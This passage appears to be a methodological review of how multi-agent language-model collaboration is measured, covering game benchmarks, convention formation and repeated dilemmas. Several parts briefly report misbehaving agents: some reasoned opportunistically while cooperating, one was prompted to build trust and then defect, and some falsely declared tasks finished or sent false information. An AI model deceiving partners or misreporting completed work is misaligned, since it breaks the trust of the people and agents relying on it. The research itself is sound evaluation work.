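Gemini and Gemma reasoned about their teammates' intentions equally often, but Gemini's coordination score on Hard was twice as high. The labels don't record whether the inferences were correct. The models differed more in how often they wrote their plans down. When Gemini made a plan in its reasoning, it also wrote a plan in its notes or messages 89% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemma. Teammates can't use a plan that stays in an agent's reasoning, and the agent itself may have lost it by the next turn.

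At step 9, for example, Gemini's warrior wrote a note planning to complete a handover, move west at step 10, and give wood to a teammate at step 11, because it expected the teammate to ask for some by then. Gemma more often used its notes to record where everyone was standing, which the next prompt would include anyway.

Neither model wrote much about the past in its notes. Words such as "tried", "failed" and "earlier" appeared in 9% of Gemini's notes and 7% of Gemma's. The agents also seldom wrote down what a teammate had promised, although they mentioned such promises in about a fifth of their reasoning. A promise disappears from the prompt after eight turns unless somebody repeats it. Fewer than 2% of messages contained a question, so agents rarely checked whether a teammate was still following the plan.

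Gemini 3 Flash, which labelled the texts, belongs to the same family as one of the two models and may recognise its style. It labelled a sample of the texts twice with reasonable consistency, but nobody compared its labels with human ones. On Hard alone, the difference in messages about timing is still clear, but the difference in messages giving tasks could be due to chance.

### Shared plans and roles in larger teams

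ALEM always has three players in these tests, so each agent has only two others to track. Another benchmark from 2026, built on an online role-playing game, has teams of 3 to 20 agents. They have 25 to 55 rounds to complete each of 100 tasks. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard combines five sticks with a bead to make a magic staff. Agents can't see each other's private state and have to coordinate through chat.

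The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 20%. None of these was its developer's strongest model, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best available agents would do.

The designers also tested Gemini 3 Flash under other conditions, apparently on about 35 of the tasks:

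| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| No messages, but a shared plan written by people | 17.6% |
| No messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Normal team | 54.3% |
| One agent sees all messages and directs the team | 60.0% |

A single agent did better than a team that couldn't talk, and the normal team did much better than both. This supports ALEM's finding that messages are essential to these agents' coordination.

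The result for the shared plan is more surprising. The designers suggest that an agent with a fixed part in a plan may keep waiting for a teammate who has fallen behind, whereas an agent without one responds to what it sees. This is plausible, but the percentages correspond to 6 tasks out of 34 and 8 out of 35, so the evidence that the plan did harm is a difference of about two tasks. A safer conclusion is that a good plan didn't help agents who couldn't revise it together.

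Sending more messages isn't enough either. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 chat messages per task and came third, while Gemini 3 Flash sent 11 and came first. DeepSeek-R1 sent fewer than 8, and its first message came in the fifth round on average, by which time some agents had probably already started on incompatible plans.

The designers sorted 61 errors in Gemini 3 Flash's messages by type. The largest group was 23 outdated or redundant messages, such as one asking about sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made. In another ten, an agent confused the roles, for example by asking the wrong teammate for coal. Nine messages contained false information, such as calling gold nuggets gold ore, and seven declared the task finished before the last steps were done. Seven more were idle chatter, and five were contradictory or proposed something impossible.

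Many of these errors involve a wrong belief about what a teammate has done or can do. They would be hard to find with a few questions at the start of an episode, because the agent's beliefs about the team may be correct then and become outdated later.

A longer time limit can make a task easier because it gives a team more chances to repair its mistakes. Cutting the limit from 50 rounds to 10 reduced Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 54% to 37%. The number of steps that depend on each other is a better measure than the time limit of how much a task demands over time.

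### Tracing which actions contributed

The role-playing benchmark also has a measure called causal collaboration effectiveness, which is meant to capture more than success. A language model acting as judge first picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then works backwards through the rounds and marks each earlier action that helped make a marked action possible. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all actions and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of marked ones, the score is

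$$\text{CCE} = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Suppose the lumberjack, woodworker and wizard take nine actions each to make the staff. The judge starts with the wizard's final action and works back through delivering the sticks, making them, delivering the logs and chopping the trees, along with any messages that helped. If it marks 12 of the 27 actions as contributing, the team scores 12/27, or 0.44. The other 15 might include walking in the wrong direction or asking for the same logs twice.

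The same marks give a score for each agent. If the judge marked six of the lumberjack's actions, four of the woodworker's and two of the wizard's, their scores would be 0.67, 0.44 and 0.22. The wizard's low score may not be its own fault, since it had to wait for the others.

A failed task counts as 0, however well the agents worked together up to that point. The average over all tasks is therefore the success rate multiplied by the average score on completed tasks. Dividing by the success rate shows what the measure adds:

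| Model | Success rate | Average causal score | Implied score on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 |

The last column hardly varies, so for these models the average causal score mostly reflects the success rate. On the tasks Gemini completed, about three-fifths of its actions helped. Its average is 0.320 because nearly half of its tasks contributed zeros, not because two-thirds of its actions were useless.

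Two models that the designers added later score only 0.34 and 0.32 on completed tasks. This may reflect a real difference, but those models played a different version of the tasks, and one result is provisional. Even within one version, each model completes a different set of tasks, so it would be fairer to compare two models only on tasks that both completed.

The judge seems fairly reliable, since a person who checked 84 of its decisions agreed with 82% of them. The ranking of the four agents also stayed the same when the designers used two other models as judges. That is only limited evidence of reliability, because every judge has to give failed tasks 0, and those zeros account for most of the gap between the best and worst models. The judge also has instructions to mark any action that was even somewhat helpful, so the scores are probably too high.

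Even a perfect judge would measure efficiency more than collaboration. Suppose ten agents face a task that two can do, and the other eight sensibly keep out of the way. Each agent has to choose an action every round, even if only to sleep, so the eight lower the team's score. It would help to count how many of the causal links run from one agent to another, rather than between one agent's own actions. For example, a link from the lumberjack's logs to the woodworker's sticks is evidence that they worked together.

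### Scoring requests and responses

*Collab-Overcooked* (2025), by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks and scores asking for help separately from giving it.

The first measure, progress completeness, averages a score for each agent's sequence of actions:

$$PC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{TES}(\bar h_k)$$

$K$ is the number of agents, $\bar h_k$ is everything agent $k$ did until the task ended or time ran out, and TES is a score that rises with progress and falls with redundant actions. The team score is the average across agents, so a team with one cook at 0.9 and another at 0.3 gets the same 0.6 as a team with two cooks at 0.6. Each agent's score is therefore worth reporting as well.

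The second measure, initiating capability, is the share of the necessary collaborations in which an agent made a request that would move the task forward. The third, responding capability, is whether the other agent responded correctly. Suppose a dish requires five exchanges between two cooks. The first cook makes a useful request for four of them, so its initiating score is 80%. If the second cook then fetches the wrong ingredient for two of those four, the problem is in its responses. The causal measure would give the team 0 if the dish was never finished, and wouldn't show which cook was at fault.

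The approach depends on knowing which collaborations a task requires. This is feasible when the task follows a recipe, but in an open world like ALEM, a team can get iron in many ways, and a request that looks useless may be part of a plan the evaluators didn't anticipate. A request can also be correct by these measures but badly timed, for example when the partner is busy with something more urgent.

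### Plotting collaboration over time

All these measures give one number for a whole episode, so they can't show when the collaboration broke down. In the role-playing game, Gemini 3 Flash had an average partial success rate of 71.5% and completed 52% of the tasks. The designers conclude that agents start well but fail late. The gap between these two rates isn't enough to establish this, because a team that never started on one of its objectives can get the same partial score as a team that nearly finished them all.

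Plotting joint tasks against time gives a clearer picture. Here are two invented teams that each complete 12 joint tasks in 400 steps:

| Steps | 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Team B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Team A seems to collapse, while Team B starts slowly and improves. The average time of completion summarises this difference and, using the midpoint of each period, is about step 117 for Team A and step 283 for Team B.

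A falling count may only mean that a team has run out of things to do together. The researcher should also count opportunities, such as moments when two agents are near a joint task and have the right tools. If Team A had 8, 5, 2 and 0 opportunities in the four periods, it used 75%, 80% and 100% of them before they ran out, so its collaboration didn't collapse. ALEM's reward curve would also understate continued collaboration, because a second joint task of the same kind earns nothing. The plot should count every joint action, including repeats.

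Averages over several teams can create trends that no team shows. Suppose six careless teams complete one joint task per hundred steps and are all dead by step 200, while four careful teams complete four per hundred steps throughout. The average among living teams rises from 2.2 to 4 after the careless ones die, although no team has improved. Plotting how many teams are still alive, and following the same teams from start to finish, avoids this mistake. It also helps to look at each team's curve separately, because if ten teams stop cooperating abruptly but at different times, their average will decline smoothly, as if they had lost coordination gradually.

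Once a researcher has found a real collapse in collaboration, a restart can help explain it. The researcher saves the game just after the collapse and lets new copies of the same agents continue from there, without the old notes or messages. If the new copies cooperate much better, the old notes and messages were probably the problem, perhaps because they contained an outdated plan. If the new copies do just as badly, the cause is more likely to be the position they inherited, for example one where the iron is gone and the miner is dead, or the greater difficulty of the remaining tasks. Starting the same agents from a position that a more successful team had reached at the same step would help separate these last two explanations.

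## Testing collaboration over repeated games

Repeated games test whether LLM agents gain something from a shared history. When the partners' interests agree, the games test whether they develop conventions that make the work easier, just as two people who cook together every evening soon stop discussing who chops the onions. Other games test whether partners keep cooperating when each could gain by defecting. An agent can do well at one and badly at the other, so each ability needs its own test.

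### Do partners settle on shorter names?

The usual test of conventions is the repeated reference game. A speaker describes one picture from a set, a listener tries to pick it out, and the same pictures come back in later rounds. People need fewer words as the game goes on. In an example from *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), two people tried several ways of describing a pair of baskets in the first two rounds and settled on shorter wording by the third.

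*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) ran this test on five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The speaker had to describe each of four similar images once in each of six repetitions, and could see the whole history of the game. GPT-4 played the listener. For each repetition, the study measured how often the listener chose correctly, how long the messages were, and how many words were new since the last message about the same image, relative to the message's length. Shortening "the grey dog on the red sofa" to "grey dog" adds no new words, but changing it to "sleepy hound" does, and the listener has to work out the reference again.

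When the prompt explained only the game, no model became more efficient. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later repetitions and kept adding new words. The two weaker models repeated their earlier messages almost word for word, even when those messages had misled the listener. The three stronger models shortened their messages when told to, but they still changed the wording. Their messages became shorter and more stable only when the prompt also told them to reuse earlier words and stick to the shortest version that worked.

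GPT-4 did better as a listener. When it received messages recorded from human games, its accuracy improved over the repetitions much as people's did. It could follow a convention others were forming, although it didn't form one itself.

The last prompt practically describes the result the researchers were looking for, so success with it shows that a model can follow instructions about conventions, but not that it develops them unprompted. A test should compare prompts that describe the result with prompts that don't, as *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) does with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

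*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models on data from human conversations, after which they formed conventions better in a reference game that was not part of the training. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) points to the lack of a penalty for long messages in the ordinary game. Without one, an agent that scores a point for every correct choice has no reason to be brief.

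### Shared history or shared habits?

If two agents use the same words for a picture, they may have agreed on them, or both may have been likely to choose them anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these explanations by comparing 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people. Each board had 20 tangrams, abstract shapes without obvious names. Players gained one point for a correct choice, lost two for a wrong one, and swapped roles after each success.

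The researchers also built artificial pairs from the recorded games. They matched a round from one pair with a round in which another pair described the same shape at about the same stage. Both speakers had experience with the shape but had not played with each other. If partners develop private names for the shapes, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones.

This was true of people, and the difference grew over the game. The GPT-5 agents' wording overlapped almost completely in both kinds of pair, with no significant difference. The agents chose correctly in 95% of rounds, so they communicated well enough, but they used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people. They started with long descriptions and didn't shorten them.

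But the agents had less opportunity to develop names. A session ended as soon as an agent gave away the target's label, so agent pairs averaged only 20 rounds, compared with 78 for human pairs. With 20 shapes on the board, agent pairs described each shape about once on average, and human pairs nearly four times. The agents were also set to write a medium amount of text, which may have kept their messages long. The study is good evidence that matching words don't prove a shared convention, but weaker evidence about what GPT-5 would do after a hundred rounds.

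Software agents allow a more direct test than artificial pairs. After two pairs have played for a while, the researcher can swap their listeners and let all four agents keep their memories. If the pairs have developed private names, the listeners should make more mistakes just after the swap, or the speakers should need to explain more.

A researcher also has to rule out the effect of general practice, since players may become faster because they know the task. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) did this with 163 pairs of people by including control pictures that didn't recur in the same way. Players became faster with both kinds of picture, but significantly more so with the repeated ones. Without such a control, shorter messages in round six could just mean that the speaker has learned how much detail a listener needs.

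### Agreement across a group

In a naming game, players only have to choose the same name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model in a group and paired them at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters. It gained points if its partner chose the same letter and lost points otherwise. It could see its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

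The whole group agreed on a letter by round 15 when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, but took longer with the older Llama 2. Groups of 200 also agreed on a letter and then kept to it. Partners therefore matched much more often over time, since two agents choosing at random from ten letters would match only 10% of the time. But the experiment can't show whether they became more concise, because every message was a single letter.

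The agents may have needed to understand very little about each other's intentions. In a version with two letters, an agent that matched its first partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that didn't match switched 97.3% of the time. A short program could follow the same rule, keeping its letter after a match and switching after a mismatch, without representing what anyone else intends. Because partners changed constantly, the convention also belonged to the group rather than to a particular pair.

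Some agreements didn't require interaction. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A because nearly all of them preferred it from the beginning. With other sets of letters, individual agents showed no initial preference, yet their groups still favoured certain letters. Researchers should therefore record each agent's first choice before it interacts with others, and count only later agreement as evidence of a convention that formed during play.

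### When retaliation can sustain cooperation

Sticking to a shared name costs neither partner anything. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player that keeps cooperating passes up a higher reward in every round. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
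| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a repeated game, a player who defects now can lose more than they gain if this makes their partner defect later. Let $\delta$ be the continuation probability, the chance that each round is followed by another. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever.

Call the reward for mutual cooperation $R$, the reward for defecting against a cooperator $T$, and the reward for mutual defection $P$. A player that keeps cooperating can expect

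$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

A player that defects now gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round:

$$T + \delta P + \delta^2 P + \dots = T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives the threshold:

$$R \ge T - \delta(T-P) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{3-2}{3-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

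The table shows the expected totals on either side of it.

| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Keep cooperating | Defect now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 102 |

Above the threshold, two selfish players can sustain cooperation, but they may not. If each expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is still the best response, however likely the game is to continue. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. In a known last round, neither has anything to lose by defecting. Both expect this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

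### What a cooperation rate can't distinguish

Suppose two copies of an agent cooperate in all 30 rounds of a test. The agent may be reciprocating, or it may cooperate whatever its partner does. It may also be waiting for a better moment to defect. The rate is 100% in each case. Scripted partners can separate these possibilities because they do things that a cooperative copy never would:

| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner defects only in round 10 |
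|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally kind | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |
| Tit for tat | Always cooperates | Cooperates only in round 1 | Defects only in round 11 |
| Grim trigger | Always cooperates | Cooperates only in round 1 | Defects from round 11 on |
| Tit for tat until round 30, then always defects | Defects from round 31 on | Cooperates only in round 1 | Defects in round 11 and from round 31 on |

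A partner that always defects shows whether an agent cooperates unconditionally, and a partner that defects once shows whether the agent forgives. A partner that always cooperates is the easiest to exploit, but the test has to last long enough for exploitation to appear. It also helps to give the agent a reason to defect, which the researcher might do by announcing the last round or raising the reward for defecting in one round. With a continuation probability of 0.8 and a partner that plays grim trigger, an agent that cooperates can expect 10 points, and one that defects can expect the reward for defecting plus 4. Defecting therefore earns more points once that reward exceeds 6.

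A partner that chooses at random is useful for measuring reciprocity, because it shows the agent plenty of both moves. The measure is how much more often the agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated:

$$\rho = \Pr(C_t \mid \text{partner cooperated in } t-1) - \Pr(C_t \mid \text{partner defected in } t-1)$$

Here $C_t$ means that the agent cooperates in round $t$. Tit for tat gives a $\rho$ of 1. Unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection both give 0, so a report also needs the cooperation rate to tell them apart.

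Earlier findings on forgiveness conflict, which is another reason to publish these responses separately. Tewolde and colleagues cite work by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello in which older models retaliated less than people do. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, in which models often stayed unforgiving after a defection.

### Adding reasoning and messages to the record

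An agent that plans to defect in round 31 may cooperate until then, but its reasoning may reveal the plan earlier. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores actions, reasoning and messages separately in 24 mixed-motive games. It uses fixed rules to calculate the action scores from statistics such as how often an agent cooperates or retaliates. A language model rates each stated reason for qualities such as motivation and attention to the other player, and messages are labelled from a list of 15 kinds of social act. The researchers tested 11 models and 50 people, with and without communication, and included tit for tat, constant defection and random play as scripted baselines.

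Here are four models' scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

| Model | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 | 93 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| GPT-5 pro | 94 | 96 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 92 | 97 | 72 |

The models have similar action scores, but those that reason the most have much lower message scores. Xie and colleagues call this overthinking and undercommunicating. They also found that some agents cooperated while reasoning opportunistically, which an action score would not show. People were more consistent across the three measures, although the best models got better outcomes.

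These scores are harder to interpret than a cooperation rate. An action score of 96 combines several statistics, so a reader can't tell from it what the agent did after a defection. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the reasoning and was also one of the models under test. Its ratings placed it fifth of 11 on reasoning in this game, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself there. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so opportunistic reasoning is best followed up with a further test, such as raising the reward for defecting to see whether the agent defects more.

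### How longer memory changed cooperation

Agents can fail within one long episode because they forget a promise, but Liu and colleagues found that remembering more could make cooperation worse in repeated dilemmas. Each of seven open models played four games with copies of itself, for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted the agents to aim for long-term reward and told them that the game would continue after each round with a probability of 0.99. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each condition three times.

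One game was the prisoner's dilemma. Another was the public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally, so each player gets back only half of its own contribution. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty, so each is tempted to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the return.

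Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows one large decline and one stable result from each game.

| Game | Model | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 4% |
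| Public goods | Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 89% | 8% |
| Traveller's dilemma | Llama-4-Scout | 99% | 100% |
| Trust | Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% |
| Trust | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98% | 98% |

No model was stable in all four games. Most models cooperated little when they could see no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate rose from 3% with no history to 100% with a single round. Some of the 18 declines were small. Mistral-7B's rate in the trust game, for example, fell only from 38% to 35%.

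Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so their longer histories contained almost nothing but cooperation. Their stable results therefore provide little evidence of how well they would recover from a defection. Scripting a defection in round 10 would test whether a model with 80 rounds of memory recovers more slowly than one with two.

The length of the games also affects the results. The researchers report 378,000 reasoning traces, which exactly matches the number of rounds in the main experiment if every run lasted 500 rounds. With a real 1% chance of stopping after each round, games would last about 100 rounds on average, so the reported averages give a lot of weight to rounds that the agents had little reason to expect. For Gemma-3-12B in the trust game, average reward fell from 8.6 to 5.2 as visible history grew from two rounds to 80.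 When the researchers weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, the fall was smaller, from 8.8 to 6.3.

To find out whether the length of the history or its content caused the decline, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length alone can't be the cause. But the invented rounds also made each agent's partner look trustworthy, and any agent that reciprocates should then cooperate more. The experiment therefore shows that the agents respond to the record, but not that they respond too strongly.

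Pairing agents with memories of different lengths is more informative, because both agents then face the same events. In the trust game, a Llama-4-Scout agent that could see 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner, which could see two. A short memory has much the same effect as forgiveness, because old defections drop out of the prompt.

Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 rounds of the trust game, it cooperated 100% of the time if it gave only its decision and 7% if it reasoned first. This was the largest difference the researchers found, and for this comparison they tested each model on the game in which it struggled most.

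Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on public goods game reasoning that emphasised long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, which was not in the training data. They take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate unconditionally. Testing it against a partner that always defects would help distinguish the two explanations, because a forward-looking agent should stop cooperating with that partner.

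### Four ways to support cooperation

*CoopEval* uses the same four types of game to compare mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They paired every model with every other and told each agent to maximise its own points.

With repetition, the same players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. With reputation, players get a new partner each round and can see what that partner did before. In one version, they can also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved.

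Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose rules everyone can read. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Contracts let players agree to transfer points depending on their moves. If anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma must give the other player 2 points, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1, so each player does better by cooperating. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

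The scores below are averages over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models became more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partner's past moves | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation: earlier partners' moves too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
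| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, including those that didn't reason first. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with above-average scores gradually replace the others. Individual agents don't learn during the simulation, so the increase from 0.59 to 0.99 means that the models that did best under repetition also cooperated with each other.

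A high score with contracts is weak evidence of trust between partners, because a good contract makes cooperation the best move whatever the other player does. One well-designed proposal is often enough to get the whole group to cooperate. Games with contracts test whether agents can recognise and accept a useful rule, while repeated games test whether they can sustain cooperation without one.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that it barely affected cooperation. They tested 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which are all above the 0.5 threshold where a selfish player could reasonably cooperate, so the result doesn't show that the models ignore the future. Adding a condition at 0.3 would test this, because cooperation should stop there if the models take the future into account.

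### When partners change

Cooperation fell by roughly half when the agents had a new partner each round. In this setting, a defection worsens the next partner's opinion of the agent instead of provoking the victim, so agents have to punish strangers who defected against others and reward those who cooperated. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they didn't reward cooperation. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no history.

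Mixing the models also gave a few defectors more influence. Two cooperative agents that always play each other never meet GPT-4o, but when partners change, any agent can meet it, and one that defects against it may look like a defector to its next partner. The agents did slightly worse when they had information about earlier partners, although this should help them tell justified punishment from exploitation. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

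An older experiment suggested the opposite about such information. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used the Donor Game, in which one player can give up some resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Groups of 12 copies of a model played 12 rounds, and no two players met more than once. The richest half survived to the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations.

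Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined with GPT-4o, and showed little lasting improvement with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Donors normally saw a chain of up to three past donations: the recipient's last one, the last one by the player who had received it, and so on. Cooperation in the Claude groups grew less when donors saw only the recipient's last donation. This doesn't directly contradict *CoopEval*, because agents there could see several of a partner's own past moves even without the extra information, while these donors saw only one donation.

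Results also varied a lot among the Claude groups. Cooperation grew in the three runs where the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, and failed in the two where that average was 44% and 47%. A single run per model could therefore have produced almost any ranking of the models.

In another version, a donor could spend resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This made Claude's groups richer and Gemini's poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%, so if punishment helped Claude's groups, it must have worked mostly as a threat. Chance could also explain part of Claude's gain, because there were only five runs per condition and results varied widely between runs. All three models are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a design than as a guide to current models.

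### Is defection a failure?

Whether defecting is a mistake depends on the agent's instructions and on its partner. *CoopEval* tells agents to maximise their own points, so agents that defected in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma understood the game correctly. By the same standard, GPT-4o was wrong to cooperate about half the time in most of the one-shot games.

In the repeated game, following the same instruction requires different moves with different partners. At a continuation probability of 0.8, an agent whose partner plays tit for tat can expect 10 points if it always cooperates and 7 if it always defects. If its partner always cooperates, it can expect 10 points for cooperating and 15 for defecting. An agent that cooperates with the first partner and exploits the second has understood both and done what the prompt asked, but it may still be a partner nobody would want.

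The collapses in *The Memory Curse* are easier to call failures, because the agents had instructions to seek long-term reward and ended up with less of it. Even there, a pair may have failed without every defection being a mistake. Once a partner has defected for 50 rounds, defecting back can be the best choice left, so a researcher should look for the move that started the decline.

A researcher can separate what an agent can do from what it is trying to do by running the same games under two instructions, one to maximise its own points and the other to maximise the pair's total. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating adds a point to the pair's total whatever the partner does. An agent that defects under the first instruction and cooperates under the second was following its prompt both times. If it defects under both, the next step is to check whether it understood the payoffs by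 asking it questions about the rules, as Ashery and colleagues did in the naming game.

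## Checking what the score means

The agent that ranks first in a test may be the best collaborator, but it may also have benefited from careless opponents, lucky deals or a favorable scoring rule. Researchers can check most of these explanations in the logs, starting with illegal moves.

### Invalid moves

In *MINDGAMES*, Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026) audited a competition they ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, in which 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. Teams could keep revising their agents during an open stage. For the final stage, the agents were frozen and all ratings were reset.

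The competition used four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields. The prisoner's dilemma had three players, who could talk before each decision. In Secret Mafia, two of six players secretly work together to eliminate the others, who try to identify the pair and vote them out. Codenames is a word game for two teams of two.

| Game | Games with a recorded error, open stage | Games with a recorded error, final stage | What happens after an invalid move |
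|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | Two in a row lose the game |
| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | The harness enters "cooperate" instead |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the harness corrects some other errors |

An agent that wrote nonsense in every round of the prisoner's dilemma would appear in the results as a perfect cooperator, so the zeros for that game don't mean that every agent followed the rules. A high rank isn't evidence of cooperation either, because only the player or players with the highest total won. One team's prompt, for example, told GPT-5 to build trust by cooperating early and then defect.

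The competition rated agents with TrueSkill, which gives each agent an estimated skill and an uncertainty. Every agent starts at 25, with an uncertainty of about 8.3. After a game, the winners' estimates rise and the losers' fall, with larger changes when the result is surprising. The method works for teams and for agents that have played different numbers of games. But it uses only the result, so a win counts the same whether the agent outplayed its opponent or the opponent made an illegal move.

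Opponents' forfeits may account for nearly all the wins of an agent called Corleone. It ranked fourth of five among small open models in Colonel Blotto, winning 73 of its 183 games in the final stage. Its opponents forfeited 71 of those 183 games. If each forfeit counted as a win, Corleone won only two of the 112 games in which nobody made an error. The agent ranked below it had forfeited 77 of its 79 games.

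Secret Mafia had a bigger problem. The top-ranked small model made an error in only four of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them. One agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games, and in a six-player game, one such agent affects five others. Games that ended early averaged fewer than three turns, while a normal game lasts 8 to 12. The organisers conclude that this ranking mainly reflects which agents survived other agents' mistakes.

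They suggest reading a ranking this way whenever more than about 30% of games contain an error and the median failed game ends less than halfway through its expected length. This is a useful warning sign, but they based the thresholds on the same four games, so they may not apply to others.

### What a Codenames win measures

Codenames is the only one of the four games built around helping a partner understand. The board has 25 words. Each team has a spymaster, who knows which words belong to the team, and an operative, who doesn't. The spymaster gives a one-word clue and the number of words it relates to, and the operative guesses words on the board. The first team to find all its words wins, but a team that picks the "assassin" word loses immediately.

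In one published game of Codenames, the red spymaster gave the clue "metal" for three words, and the operative correctly chose "brass" and "plant". The operative has to infer which connections the spymaster had in mind, and the spymaster has to predict which ones the operative will see, so the game is a good test of first- and second-order theory of mind.

However, a clue may not contain any word on the board, and 339 of the 879 games in the final stage ended with an illegal clue. A team's results therefore depend on following this rule as well as on understanding each other. Here are two invented pairs:

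| | Careful pair | Perceptive pair |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost through their own illegal clue | 5% | 25% |
| Games won through the opponents' illegal clue | 35% | 25% |
| Games without an error | 60% | 50% |
| Share of error-free games won | 50% | 70% |
| **All games won** | **65%** | **60%** |

The careful pair ranks higher, although the perceptive pair is better at giving and interpreting clues.

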